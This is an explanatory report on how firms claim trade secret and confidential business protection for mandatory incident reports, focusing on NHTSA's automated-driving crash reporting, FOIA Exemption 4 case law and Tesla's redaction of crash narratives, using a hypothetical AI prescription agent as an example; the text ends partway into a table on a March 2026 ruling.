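# Trade secret claims and redaction in mandatory AI incident reports

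## What is a mandatory incident report, and what can a firm keep out of public view?

A mandatory incident report is a report that a firm must by law file with a public authority after a harmful or potentially harmful event. Carmakers file them after certain crashes, and medical device manufacturers file them after injuries and malfunctions. Many companies must report breaches of their computer systems, and laws passed since 2024 require AI developers to file similar reports. The report is usually a form with fixed fields (date, place, product, injury) and one free-text field, the narrative, where the firm describes what happened. Most of these laws let the firm ask the authority to withhold parts of the report from the public as trade secrets or as confidential business information (CBI), a broader US category of commercial information. The authority keeps the full text and publishes a version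 with those parts removed, or redacted.

### What the reports are for

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports under its Standing General Order of 2021, last amended in 2025. The order covers automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the human driver remains responsible. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency looks for patterns across crashes and for systematic problems in particular vehicles, either of which may point to a defect. It expects about 9,574 reports a year from some 110 companies, and an analyst spends about fifteen minutes on most reports. At that speed, the agency is using the reports to pick out the crashes that deserve an investigation. The reports also help it judge whether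 a manufacturer has met its duty to recall defective vehicles.

Rivals can also use the reports to check similar products for the same fault, and buyers can use them to be more careful. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes the narrative as a valuable source for safety researchers and the public on how a crash occurred.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared reporting templates from the European Commission, the OECD and a research centre at Georgetown University, and found no consensus on the role of an AI incident report. A report might give enough detail to work out causes, only flag an event for investigation, or help find patterns across many firms, and each use requires different information. The choice also matters for confidentiality, because redaction withholds information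 from outside researchers, competitors and customers, who have only the public copy, but not from the authority's analysts, who screen reports using the full copy.

### What the firm files, what the authority holds and what the public sees

Corvane, a hypothetical firm, has an AI agent that renews repeat prescriptions for clinics. After a software update, the agent reads body weights in pounds as kilograms and approves excessive doses for eleven patients, one of whom goes to hospital. Corvane has the agent's logs, the code change history and a week of emails raising concerns, but it files a two-page form. The authority stores the form and may also ask for the logs, while the public gets a redacted copy of the form.

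Readers of incident databases can easily confuse these stages, but missing information has a different cause and remedy at each one. Some events never enter the system, so a records request cannot recover a report of them. Since June 2025, for example, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has not required a report when another car strikes an automated vehicle in a minor crash and does less than $1,000 of damage; the earlier version covered every ADS crash. The authority also often holds far more than the report. When NHTSA asked Tesla in March 2026 for data on eight crashes from the reporting programme, the company sent a separate submission and asked to keep the marked material in it confidential. A redacted field is a narrower loss because the government still holds the text, and the agency or a court can release it.

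### Trade secrets and the wider class around them

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets US companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. It uses the definition in the U.S. Code (2021), which covers almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information that meets certain conditions. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, divides these into three: the information must actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets the same three conditions, in wording that WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, traces to the TRIPS Agreement on trade.

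These laws prohibit theft and misuse, and they do not limit a regulator's powers. The EU directive does not affect rules that require a firm to disclose information, including trade secrets, to an authority or the public, so Corvane may have to report even a valid trade secret. The directive also does not affect rules that let authorities publish what firms have submitted. It gives a firm no remedy against a person who reveals wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

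In the United States, what the authority may then withhold depends on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request an agency's records. The act's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. "Trade secret" has a narrower meaning here. NHTSA's regulation on confidentiality claims, *Confidential Business Information* (eCFR, 2003), limits it to a secret and commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make or process goods and results from innovation or substantial effort. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, one appeals court preferred the narrow definition because the broad one would leave nothing for the exemption's second category, confidential commercial information, to cover.

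Firms rely mostly on that second category, CBI, which covers trade secrets and any other commercial or financial information that is confidential, even if it isn't used to make anything. In one request to NHTSA, Honda listed complaints, field reports, warranty claims, design changes and its own assessment of an alleged defect, few of which would count as a formula or a process. But the category has limits. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, the federal appeals court for the western states ordered the release of reports on the make-up of contractors' workforces. The court read "commercial" to cover only information that is an object of commerce or has commerce as its subject, so information doesn't qualify just because a company filed it.

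### Privacy, security and legal privilege

Some of what Corvane wants to remove is not commercial information. The patient's date of birth is a privacy matter. The exact request that makes the agent skip its dose check is a security matter until Corvane repairs the fault. A paragraph of advice from Corvane's lawyers may fall under legal privilege, which protects confidential communication between lawyer and client.

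The law treats business confidentiality as a separate ground for withholding information from others such as personal privacy and national security. NHTSA withholds the last six characters of vehicle identification numbers in certain death and injury reports because disclosing them would invade personal privacy, which falls under a different exemption from the one for business information. The EU AI Act's *Article 78 Confidentiality* (2024) lists trade secrets and confidential business information separately from public and national security, investigations and court proceedings. The State Bar of Michigan's summary, *Energy & Policy Inst. v. Tennessee Valley Auth* (2026), describes a dispute in which a US appeals court in May 2026 treated commercial confidentiality, privileged government documents and personal privacy as distinct issues.

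The reason for a redaction affects how much a firm can withhold and for how long. Removing a patient's name leaves the account of the failure intact, and a security risk may end once the software is patched. A claim of business confidentiality can cover the account itself and last for years.

### Embarrassment and lawsuits

A firm may also want to withhold a report because it makes the firm look careless or because an injured patient's lawyer could use it. These motives are understandable, but neither makes the contents a trade secret. Trade secret law protects secrets that a competitor could use. The fact that Corvane's engineers had switched off a dose check is evidence for a plaintiff, but it wouldn't help a rival build a better product.

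US judges drew this line after reporters asked the Defense Department for audits and corrective notices on quality control at Sikorsky, which makes helicopters, and Pratt & Whitney, which makes jet engines. The two manufacturers sued to stop the release. Judge Henderson (2010), in *United Technologies Corporation v. United States Department of Defense*, held that Exemption 4 does not guard against "mere embarrassment in the marketplace" or damage to reputation. But the court still told the department to reconsider, because the documents also identified particular parts and described when and how the companies inspected them, and the department had not explained why competitors could not use those details. Many incident reports will likewise contain both embarrassing information and information that competitors could use.

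The line has also become easier to get around. Henderson applied a test of substantial competitive harm that the Supreme Court dropped in 2019. Since then, a contractor need not show such harm if it customarily keeps the information private and supplied it under an assurance of privacy, according to the National Law Review. A company can also present harm to its reputation as harm to its competitive position. Tesla argued in court that rivals might draw speculative conclusions from its crash data and use them to promote their own technology at Tesla's expense, The Drive reported. The EU directive also leaves some room for this, because its preamble counts harm to a holder's "business or financial interests" as a sign of commercial value. A damages award harms financial interests, but it would be a stretch to say that a crash report has commercial value for that reason.

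### Why firms and regulators want confidentiality

There are good reasons to withhold some of this material, and fair competition is the plainest. A firm that must file has no choice about handing over what it knows, and its competitors may get to read it for nothing. Pratt & Whitney's director of quality for military engines swore that a competitor with similar expertise could use the audit findings to improve its own manufacturing. Publication is also irreversible, a point the European Union makes in the directive's preamble. An agency that wrongly withholds a sentence can release it next year, while an agency that wrongly publishes one can do nothing. (The delay has a price too, if other clinics are running agents with the same fault.)

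Regulators have their own interest in confidentiality, because it can make firms more candid. The Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Guide* (2004) argues that Exemption 4 encourages firms to volunteer useful information and gives the government some assurance that it is reliable. The EU's AI Act refers to trustful cooperation. This argument is somewhat weaker where filing is compulsory, since NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day from a company that does not report fully and truthfully. But penalties are better at making firms file than at making them frank, and an accurate narrative can contain little information. It is hard for an agency to judge how much publication reduces candour. In the Sikorsky case, a regional office refused the reporter's request on the grounds that release would reduce the quality of what contractors supplied. Within a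 year, its superiors had read the same documents and reached the opposite decision.

Early reports can also be wrong. The Standing General Order gives a company five days to report a serious crash, so the report is often due before the company's engineers know the cause. A mistaken first account may keep circulating after it has been corrected.

### The path of a claim

Suppose Corvane's authority follows NHTSA's procedure, which sets out every step. Corvane files the form through a web portal. In the narrative, it explains the confusion between pounds and kilograms, gives the confidence score above which the agent approves a renewal without a pharmacist, and admits that engineers had switched off the dose check to shorten waiting times.

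The company then makes its claim by ticking a box beside the narrative field and putting square brackets around the words it wants to protect. Under NHTSA's order, a ticked box without brackets is not a valid claim, although nothing prevents a company from bracketing the whole narrative. Corvane brackets the confidence score and the sentence about the dose check.

Corvane must then substantiate its claim with reasons and evidence. It must describe the information, name the legal standard it relies on, explain what harm disclosure would do and state how long it wants protection. An official certifies under penalty of perjury that, to the best of their knowledge, the information has never become available outside the company. The claim for the confidence score is easy to substantiate, because Corvane found the score through months of testing. For the dose check, Corvane writes that the sentence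 reveals its "internal safety architecture". Real letters can be about as general. In Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which covers the data on the eight crashes, the paragraph on competitive harm has three sentences. They state that release would cause substantial harm, that the material reveals how Tesla's software works and transmits data, and that it reveals how Tesla investigates incidents. Under NHTSA's rules, nonspecific assertions may lead to a denial.

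The agency's chief counsel decides whether the bracketed words are confidential. If someone has made a FOIA request for the report, the counsel has twenty working days to decide, with extensions. Otherwise, the eCFR text requires only a decision within a reasonable period, at the counsel's discretion. The agency treats the bracketed words as confidential until then, so Corvane's redactions take effect on the day it files. If nobody requests the report, they may stand for a long time before any official reviews them. The public version shows the narrative with a notice of redaction in place of each bracketed passage.

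Suppose a journalist asks for the redacted details, and the counsel upholds the claim for the confidence score but rejects it for the dose check. Corvane can petition for reconsideration, and the sentence about the dose check stays hidden while the counsel considers the petition. If the petition fails, Corvane can sue the agency to prevent release, as Sikorsky and Pratt & Whitney did. The journalist can also sue the agency to get the score. The agency must then show that the exemption applies and that release would foreseeably harm an interest the exemption protects. A U.S. District Court (2026) restated this test in a case against the health department. The agency can also reopen a decision in Corvane's favour later, because facts have changed or because time has passed.

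### Four designs

Legislators have not always chosen this procedure, and the alternatives differ in where they stop the information.

- **Claims field by field.** The firm files every report in full and asks for protection of particular entries, which under NHTSA's order can be only the software version, the narrative and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the roads and conditions for which its designers built the system).
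- **Exemption from individual filing.** The authority excuses the firm from reporting each event separately and accepts periodic summaries, as the US Food and Drug Administration has done for some medical devices, so that even the authority may lack the single case.
- **Confidentiality of the whole report by statute.** A law closes an entire class of reports to the public, and no one has to justify a particular redaction; the Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists US laws that courts have recognised as having this kind of effect.
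- **A public statement that the firm writes itself.** The firm publishes its own account, as listed US companies do for investors after a serious cyberattack, and chooses the wording and much of the detail.

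## How do carmakers claim confidentiality in crash reports on automated driving?

The third amendment to NHTSA's Standing General Order took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields of a crash report, yet one carmaker's claims have kept most narratives about driver assistance crashes from the public.

### Which crashes a company must report

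The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served with it. There were 106 in May 2026, including carmakers such as Honda and Ford, suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia, and developers of driverless vehicles such as Nuro. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report. If two listed companies are responsible for the same vehicle, one report is enough unless the other company has materially different information.

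A crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road in the United States and the automation was engaged at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA also counts attempts to switch the system on, even if the car rejected them. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice answering public comments on the order, NHTSA explains that the 30 seconds allow for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which is in control. Without that window, a crash would not appear in the data if the system handed back control two seconds before impact.

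A car counts as involved in a crash even if it hit nothing, for example if its sudden braking allegedly made another driver swerve into a wall. The outcome of the crash then determines whether the company must report it and how soon, and the thresholds are lower for ADS than for Level 2 driver assistance.

| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
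| A tow-away, with none of the above | No report | Within five days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000, where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | No report | Monthly |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000, where another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The five days are calendar days, and monthly reports are due on the fifteenth of the following month. A company that has filed a five-day report must update it if it receives materially new information about certain fields, including the narrative, but it doesn't have to look for that information.

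The reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash, which may be long after the crash itself. NHTSA defines notice broadly, so a lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a newspaper story is enough, even if the company has not verified it. But a company does not have to report a crash it never hears about. Consumer Reports pointed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal crash investigators contacted it after a month. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed that programme to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make any company that can receive such data responsible for finding and reporting the crashes in it.

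### What the 2025 amendment stopped collecting

Before June 2025, a tow-away was enough to make a crash involving Level 2 driver assistance reportable. Now the manufacturer need not report such a crash unless an air bag went off, someone went to hospital or the crash involved a vulnerable road user. NHTSA kept the tow-away trigger for ADS because those systems have more control over the vehicle and so warrant closer oversight. The amendment also ended reports of some minor ADS crashes, as the previous section described. In the agency's experience, "fender benders" seldom gave it anything to act on.

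The deadlines and paperwork also changed. Companies used to have to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report within ten. They had complained that this kept staff on call through weekends and holidays, and NHTSA conceded that its own follow-up often began several days later. Companies also no longer file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and the form has fewer fields. The agency estimates that complying with the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

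The amendment also ended most duplicate reports, such as those in which a carmaker and the developer of its driving software each described the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicates added little to its investigations and sometimes caused confusion. The agency did not discuss one possible use for outside readers, who could still read an account of the crash if one company redacted its narrative and the other did not.

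### The three fields

Before any company filed a report, NHTSA determined that all but three fields on the form contain no potential confidential business information, because police and the agency's own crash databases already make the kind of information in those fields widely available. It therefore announced that it would publish them and gave companies no assurance of confidentiality.

Under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, an assurance of privacy helps a company establish that its information is confidential. The order tells companies in writing that they have no such assurance for the road type or the speed of the car, so a company that files under it would struggle to argue later that it expected secrecy for those details.

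The three exceptions are the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the narrative. A company may ask NHTSA to keep these confidential "when appropriate and appropriately supported", but NHTSA did not rule that they are confidential. It told companies that requests should be "narrowly tailored" to the specific information that the law can protect.

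The case for protecting the ODD field is weaker than for the software version or the narrative. A version name could help a rival track the pace of a company's software releases, and a narrative might explain how the software interpreted a scene. The ODD field only records whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work, and it is hard to see how a competitor could use that. A federal judge drew much the same distinction in a case brought by the Washington Post, accepting the claims for versions and narratives but not, on the evidence before the court, for ODD data (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026).

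### From the check box to the public file

If a company ticks the confidential business information box for the version or operational design domain field, the portal puts brackets around the entire answer, since the answer has no smaller part to mark. The narrative is the only field where the company must insert the brackets itself, as Corvane did, because NHTSA's instructions require it to identify the specific information it considers confidential.

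Suppose a carmaker reports that its car, with driver assistance engaged, approached a stopped fire engine at 62 mph at night and did not slow down. The report explains that the software discarded the radar signal because a filter treated stationary objects at that distance as roadside clutter, and it gives the filter's setting. A narrow confidentiality claim would mark only the setting, and perhaps the description of the filter, as confidential. Readers would still learn that the car failed to respond to a stopped fire engine, without the engineering details being disclosed to competitors.

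The company must also email its request letter and certificate to the agency's chief counsel, along with two versions of the report: a complete confidential one and a public one without the bracketed words. The portal generates both versions. One request can cover every report the company files at the same time, which keeps the paperwork manageable for a company with many crashes but also lets it give the same general reasons for a whole batch of narratives. Bracketing an entire narrative takes a few seconds, while picking out only the sensitive words requires both someone who understands the software and someone who understands the law.

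NHTSA posts the reports each month as spreadsheets that anyone can download. While a confidentiality claim is pending, the spreadsheets leave out the text that the company bracketed as confidential. They also leave out personal information, the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. On the web page that hosts the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA says it is legally prohibited from disclosing information that a company has claimed as confidential business information (CBI).

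### Which companies redact

Most large carmakers rarely claim confidentiality in their crash reports. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an investigation for the news site Electrek, Lambert (2026) reported that General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their narratives. Tesla had redacted 99.9% of its narratives, along with the software version and operational design domain (ODD) fields on virtually all of its reports. Electrek made the count itself, but others can repeat it because the spreadsheets are public and redacted fields carry a standard notice.

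Tesla's policy has a large effect on the data as a whole because the company files so many of the reports. Lambert put its share at about 85% of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. If both figures are right, the policy leaves roughly 85% of the Level 2 narratives in the public files blank.

Tesla's share of the reports does not show that its cars crash more often per mile. NHTSA warns against comparing companies this way because they do not report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. A Tesla can also alert the company to a crash almost at once, while some other carmakers rely on customers to tell them. Lambert accepts that Tesla drivers probably use driver assistance for more miles than other carmakers' customers do. These differences do not explain Tesla's redaction rate, which is a proportion of its own reports.

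Tesla's detailed vehicle data might partly explain why it redacts more than Ford does. A crash narrative based on a customer's complaint contains little that a competitor could use, whereas one based on detailed vehicle data could reveal what the car recorded and how the software behaved. This is a much weaker reason to redact nearly everything, because some crashes must have involved nothing unusual in the software.

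The public fields can still be informative. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and other vehicles struck them, killing both drivers. The public versions of Tesla's reports show that driver assistance was engaged and that the cars were at 0 mph, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). In both reports, Tesla redacted all three fields that can be claimed as confidential, including the narrative, where a reader would look for the reason the car had stopped. Electrek connected the reports to the two crashes by matching the remaining fields to local news coverage.

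### Whether a whole narrative fits inside the brackets

Mechanically, a claim to the whole narrative can pass, because the instructions set no limit on how much text can go between the brackets.

Claiming that the entire narrative is confidential is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule. NHTSA could have had the portal bracket the whole narrative automatically, as it does for the other two fields, but it wanted companies to separate the confidential parts from the rest. A typical narrative also repeats facts from elsewhere on the form, such as the type of road and the object that the car hit, and NHTSA has already ruled that those facts are not confidential business information. The company also certifies that the information has never become available outside the company, which can be true of a filter setting but not of a collision that another driver and the police saw.

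Tesla can partly defend its confidentiality claims, because the judge in the Washington Post case accepted that its crash narratives were confidential. But a ruling that NHTSA may withhold records under FOIA does not settle whether Tesla followed the agency's instructions when it drafted those claims. NHTSA could still return a claim as too broad and ask Tesla to bracket less text.

The agency has shown little sign of wanting to. In the Washington Post case, it sought judgment on Tesla's side. When it invited comments on extending the order in 2026, those who raised concerns about the public data included the transport departments of Virginia and Texas, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and Consumer Reports. Consumer Reports accepted that some technical details deserve protection, but argued that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential".

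NHTSA replied in May 2026 that it was bound by federal law and its own regulations, and that it had already limited what companies could claim. It said it would "continue to review" the redacted information to see whether it could release more. The agency left the order unchanged and did not address the practice of claiming entire narratives. It confirmed that it cannot share the redacted text with state governments, so state officials see only what the public sees, even for crashes on their own roads. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and a proposed rule could reopen the question of these claims.

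Workload may be part of the explanation. NHTSA expects about 3,704 new Level 2 reports a year. If Tesla keeps filing the same share of them and claiming confidentiality as often, the chief counsel's office would receive more than 3,000 claims a year covering entire narratives, and it would have to read each narrative closely to decide which sentences to release. Sending back overbroad claims would shift that work to the company, which knows the material better.

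### The audit of Tesla's late reports

Redaction withholds information only from the public, but a late report also withholds it from the agency. On 21 August 2025, NHTSA announced an audit query (AQ25002) into Tesla's compliance with the order. *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that the agency had found numerous crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened. Most of these reports were due one or five days after Tesla received notice of the crash. According to the document opening the audit (NHTSA, 2025), Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. The company attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

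NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in October with a list of more than a hundred reports, asked when the company first had notice of each crash and what had caused the delay. Some of the reports gave "Internal Data Process Review" as the source of Tesla's knowledge, and NHTSA asked what employees had done to find those crashes. It also asked for a history of system outages since August 2021 and asked whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for crashes it had missed.

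One question concerned a crash that killed four people and that Tesla had not reported. NHTSA cited a newspaper article in which Tesla blamed a drunk driver. The agency also asked how Tesla handles a complaint or lawsuit that its own vehicle data does not support. Under the order, such an allegation counts as notice, so a company that waits for its data to confirm a crash would be applying a stricter test than the order does. Incomplete or late answers could themselves bring penalties of up to $139 million for a related series of violations.

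Tesla sent its initial response on 21 November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked material confidential "in perpetuity". In its covering letter, Tesla argued that the response would show competitors how its cars transmit data and how the company identifies and investigates incidents. It also warned that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand, though a risk to reputation does not make information a trade secret. Finally, Tesla argued that NHTSA had long treated this kind of information as confidential and had given the company at least some assurance that it would do so again.

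The audit appears to be still open more than a year after it began, with no published finding on whether Tesla broke the rules. If the agency grants Tesla's request, the public may never see the company's full explanation for the late reports.

Tesla could claim confidentiality for so much of its response because the limit of three fields applies only to crash reports. In an investigation, a company can mark entire pages as confidential, sometimes leaving nothing to publish. In July 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a follow-up email in a separate defect investigation, and Tesla claimed confidentiality for its entire answer. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), a memo of a few lines, records that the answer has no public version.

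This makes the number of fields on the reporting form more important than it looks. Several commenters in 2026 wanted NHTSA to add fields, such as the miles each fleet drives or the exact conditions within the ODD. The agency declined, partly because it can request such details when it investigates. But the rules for investigations let a company claim that everything it submits is confidential, whereas NHTSA could have ruled in advance that a field on the form was public.

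### Early Warning Reporting

NHTSA has also used advance rulings to keep data secret in its older Early Warning Reporting system, which dates from a law Congress passed in 2000 after deadly failures of Firestone tyres. Manufacturers submit quarterly data that may point to a defect, including claims about deaths and injuries. The system was of little use for automated driving because its reports do not identify vehicles with ADS or Level 2 driver assistance, and a manufacturer need not report a death unless someone has already made a claim or alleged a defect. This is one reason NHTSA created the Standing General Order.

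For this system, NHTSA ruled that whole classes of data are confidential, including warranty claims, consumer complaints and the field reports in which dealers and company staff describe faults, so a manufacturer doesn't have to put brackets around confidential material or explain what harm publication would do. NHTSA wrote these classes into its confidentiality regulation and responded to petitions for reconsideration in a final rule of April 2004.

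With class rules, nobody has to examine a vast quantity of similar data item by item, and every manufacturer gets the same treatment. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, challenged the rules in court. It argued that early warning data would rarely be both secret and useful to a competitor, and that NHTSA had not shown why it couldn't release some of the data and withhold the rest. The group also objected to the agency's theory that a manufacturer could suffer competitive harm because consumers might misunderstand the figures or compare companies.

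NHTSA considers the crash data it collects under the Standing General Order unsuitable for comparing companies, but it publishes the data anyway, with warnings on the web page. This gives readers more information and suggests that the risk of unfair comparisons does not by itself require secrecy.

### The Dutch approval file

In Europe, Tesla has sought secrecy for an approval file rather than an incident report. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver assistance system, in April 2026 and has urged the rest of the European Union to accept it. RDW has not published the safety review behind its decision. Unlike an incident report form, the approval file has no fields that are public by default.

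Accounts differ on who decided to withhold the review. Popa wrote that RDW had sealed it at Tesla's request. Emails going back to late 2024 show Tesla pressing RDW to keep the documents secret, and in April 2025 the company asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release one of them, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go*, which drew on Reuters reporting. RDW says it made the decision itself, to protect Tesla's company secrets. Authorities in six other European countries, among them Germany, Denmark and Norway, have also refused to release data on the system's testing, including what RDW gave them.

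The secrecy matters more because Tesla's own safety figures are disputed. Carscoops reported that the company had given European regulators American data that made the system look safer than it was, by comparing Tesla crashes in which air bags deployed with a national rate that included milder crashes. RDW responded that it had not relied on those figures and had run extensive tests itself. Without the file, outside researchers cannot check what those tests measured.

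## When do US courts accept that a safety report is confidential?

When a FOIA requester sues over a withheld safety report, the agency must show a federal judge that the company keeps this kind of information private and that releasing it would foreseeably do harm. The first requirement has been much easier to meet since 2019. In March 2026, a judge in Washington applied both requirements to NHTSA's crash reports in the Washington Post's suit, and the results differed by report field and by company.

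### The competitive-harm test

Safety reports rarely count as trade secrets under FOIA's narrow definition. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* describes a case in which an appeals court held that health and safety data from clinical studies were not trade secrets, because their link to the productive process was "tangential at best". A crash report has about as little to do with how a car is built. Companies therefore argue that their reports are "confidential" commercial information. FOIA does not define "confidential", so the courts have had to define it.

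The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many FOIA cases, defined "confidential" in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a case about the finances of businesses operating in national parks. Information was confidential if releasing it was likely to make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or to substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. It was not enough that the company usually kept the information secret.

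In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the same court created an easier test for information that companies provide voluntarily. An industry institute had been sharing safety reports about events at nuclear plants with the regulator, on condition that the regulator did not publish them. The court held that voluntary material is confidential if the supplier customarily keeps it from the public. Compulsory reports stayed under the stricter test, since companies must file them even if the regulator publishes them.

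The difference mattered when the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked for information that NHTSA had collected in 1997 from nine airbag manufacturers and importers. In the appeals court's 2001 opinion, Chief Judge Edwards treated the companies' answers as voluntary because NHTSA had not obtained the paperwork clearance it needed to enforce its demand, so the easier test applied. The opinion also settled that each company's own practice counts, not its industry's, so a company can still claim confidentiality for a figure it keeps private even if its competitors publish theirs.

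Under the stricter test, agencies often lost because they offered too little evidence. In another suit by the Center for Auto Safety, over Treasury records, the judge found boilerplate justifications throughout the government's list of withheld documents and ordered a new one, according to Midpage, a legal research service. NHTSA had said that crash rates fell after Tesla added Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature, but refused to give a sceptical researcher the data behind the claim. He sued and won, as Salon (2019) reported a few months before the law changed.

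### What *Argus Leader* changed

The test changed in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received through the food stamp programme. The lower courts ordered release because the retailers had not proved substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court reversed them. The majority gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret and found no requirement of competitive harm in the statute. It held that commercial information qualifies as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

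For compulsory safety reports, the new test resembles the one the appeals court had reserved for voluntary submissions. In the hypothetical crash, the carmaker's car failed to slow for a stopped fire engine because of a radar filter. Under the 1974 test, the filter's setting might well have been confidential because a rival could use it, but the fact that the car did not slow down would have been much harder to protect. Now the carmaker can begin by showing that it never publishes its crash narratives, which applies equally to both facts.

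This gives the company control over much of the evidence. A company that has always been secretive has a better claim than one that used to publish, even if their reports are equally sensitive. The word "actually" limits this somewhat, because a company that calls information private but shares it freely fails the test.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether information counts as confidential only if the government has assured the company that it will be kept private. In a letter asking NHTSA for confidential treatment, Ford cited decisions by federal trial judges in Washington that no such assurance is needed. Ford had an interest in the outcome, but the decisions do support that view. A company can therefore still win if its regulator has not said whether it will publish the information. It has a better case than a carmaker that claims confidentiality for one of the fields NHTSA has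 said in advance it will publish.

### The foreseeable-harm requirement

The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 added a separate requirement. An agency may now withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Supreme Court did not apply this requirement in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper's request predated the act.

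The main question then became what counts as harm under Exemption 4. In *Argus Leader*, Justice Breyer wrote separately that the exemption should require at least "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests. He was in the minority, but trial judges in Washington have since used that standard for foreseeable harm. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) reports that the judge in the Post's case agreed that disclosure must threaten genuine harm to the submitter's economic or business interests and so dissuade others from submitting similar information.

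This requirement restores some of the old protection for requesters. The carmaker in the fire engine example must now explain how anyone could hurt its business by learning that the car did not slow down, which is harder than explaining the risk from revealing the filter's setting. But the requirement is looser than the 1974 test, because the harm need not be substantial and "business interests" is broader than competitive position. A firm could argue that lost sales after bad publicity harm its business interests, which would avoid the Sikorsky ruling on embarrassment.

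The concern about dissuading others from reporting applies poorly to compulsory reports, because companies must file them whether or not they are published. Publication could still make the reports less candid. An agency could look for this effect by comparing the narratives of companies that redact with those of companies that don't.

### The dispute over Tesla's crash data

The Post's case was on the court's docket by May 2024, according to Law360's *WP Company LLC v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*. The newspaper argued that NHTSA's public files left out critical details about the technology in use and about the circumstances and locations of crashes. Tesla joined the case on NHTSA's side and supplied a sworn declaration from Eddie Gates, its director for field reliability engineering. (NHTSA later addressed its questions about Tesla's late crash reports to him.)

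Electrek's *Tesla admits it would ‘suffer financial harm’ if its self-driving crash data* quotes the eight harms that Gates listed. Gates said rivals could see how Tesla identifies and examines crashes, learn when it gathers data from its cars, and copy its internal processes. Gates also said they could track how quickly the product improves, judge whether one version works better than another, and use the strengths and weaknesses of Tesla's features to build their own.

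Tesla's lawyers also argued that rivals would normally have to spend heavily to learn what Tesla has learned, and that the crash data would give them some of it for free. This is a reasonable account of competitive harm if the reports contain engineering lessons. But those lessons could also help rivals avoid dangerous faults, so keeping the reports secret could leave the rivals' customers less safe.

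Tesla also claimed "disparagement harm" from the speculative conclusions that rivals might draw. Tesla warned in the motion, quoted in *Elon Musk’s Tesla Cries ‘Competitive Harm’ Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* (Hurd, 2025), that these conclusions might be flawed because the reports may reflect only preliminary investigations. NHTSA agreed with Tesla about the harm.

Taken together, these arguments are too broad. If Tesla is harmed whether competitors draw correct or incorrect conclusions from its data, an agency can safely release very little. The crash reports also lack the mileage needed to turn a count of crashes into a rate, which weakens the claim that rivals could measure the efficacy of each version.

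The Post replied that versions could not be confidential because drivers can see them on their dashboards. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, Tesla answered that owners expect such information to stay private when they share it with the company. That expectation may protect owners against disclosure by Tesla, but it doesn't stop them from telling anyone which version they have.

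### The ruling, field by field

The judge ruled on 25 March 2026 and accepted only part of NHTSA's case.

| Information | Ground for withholding | Result |
|---|---|---|
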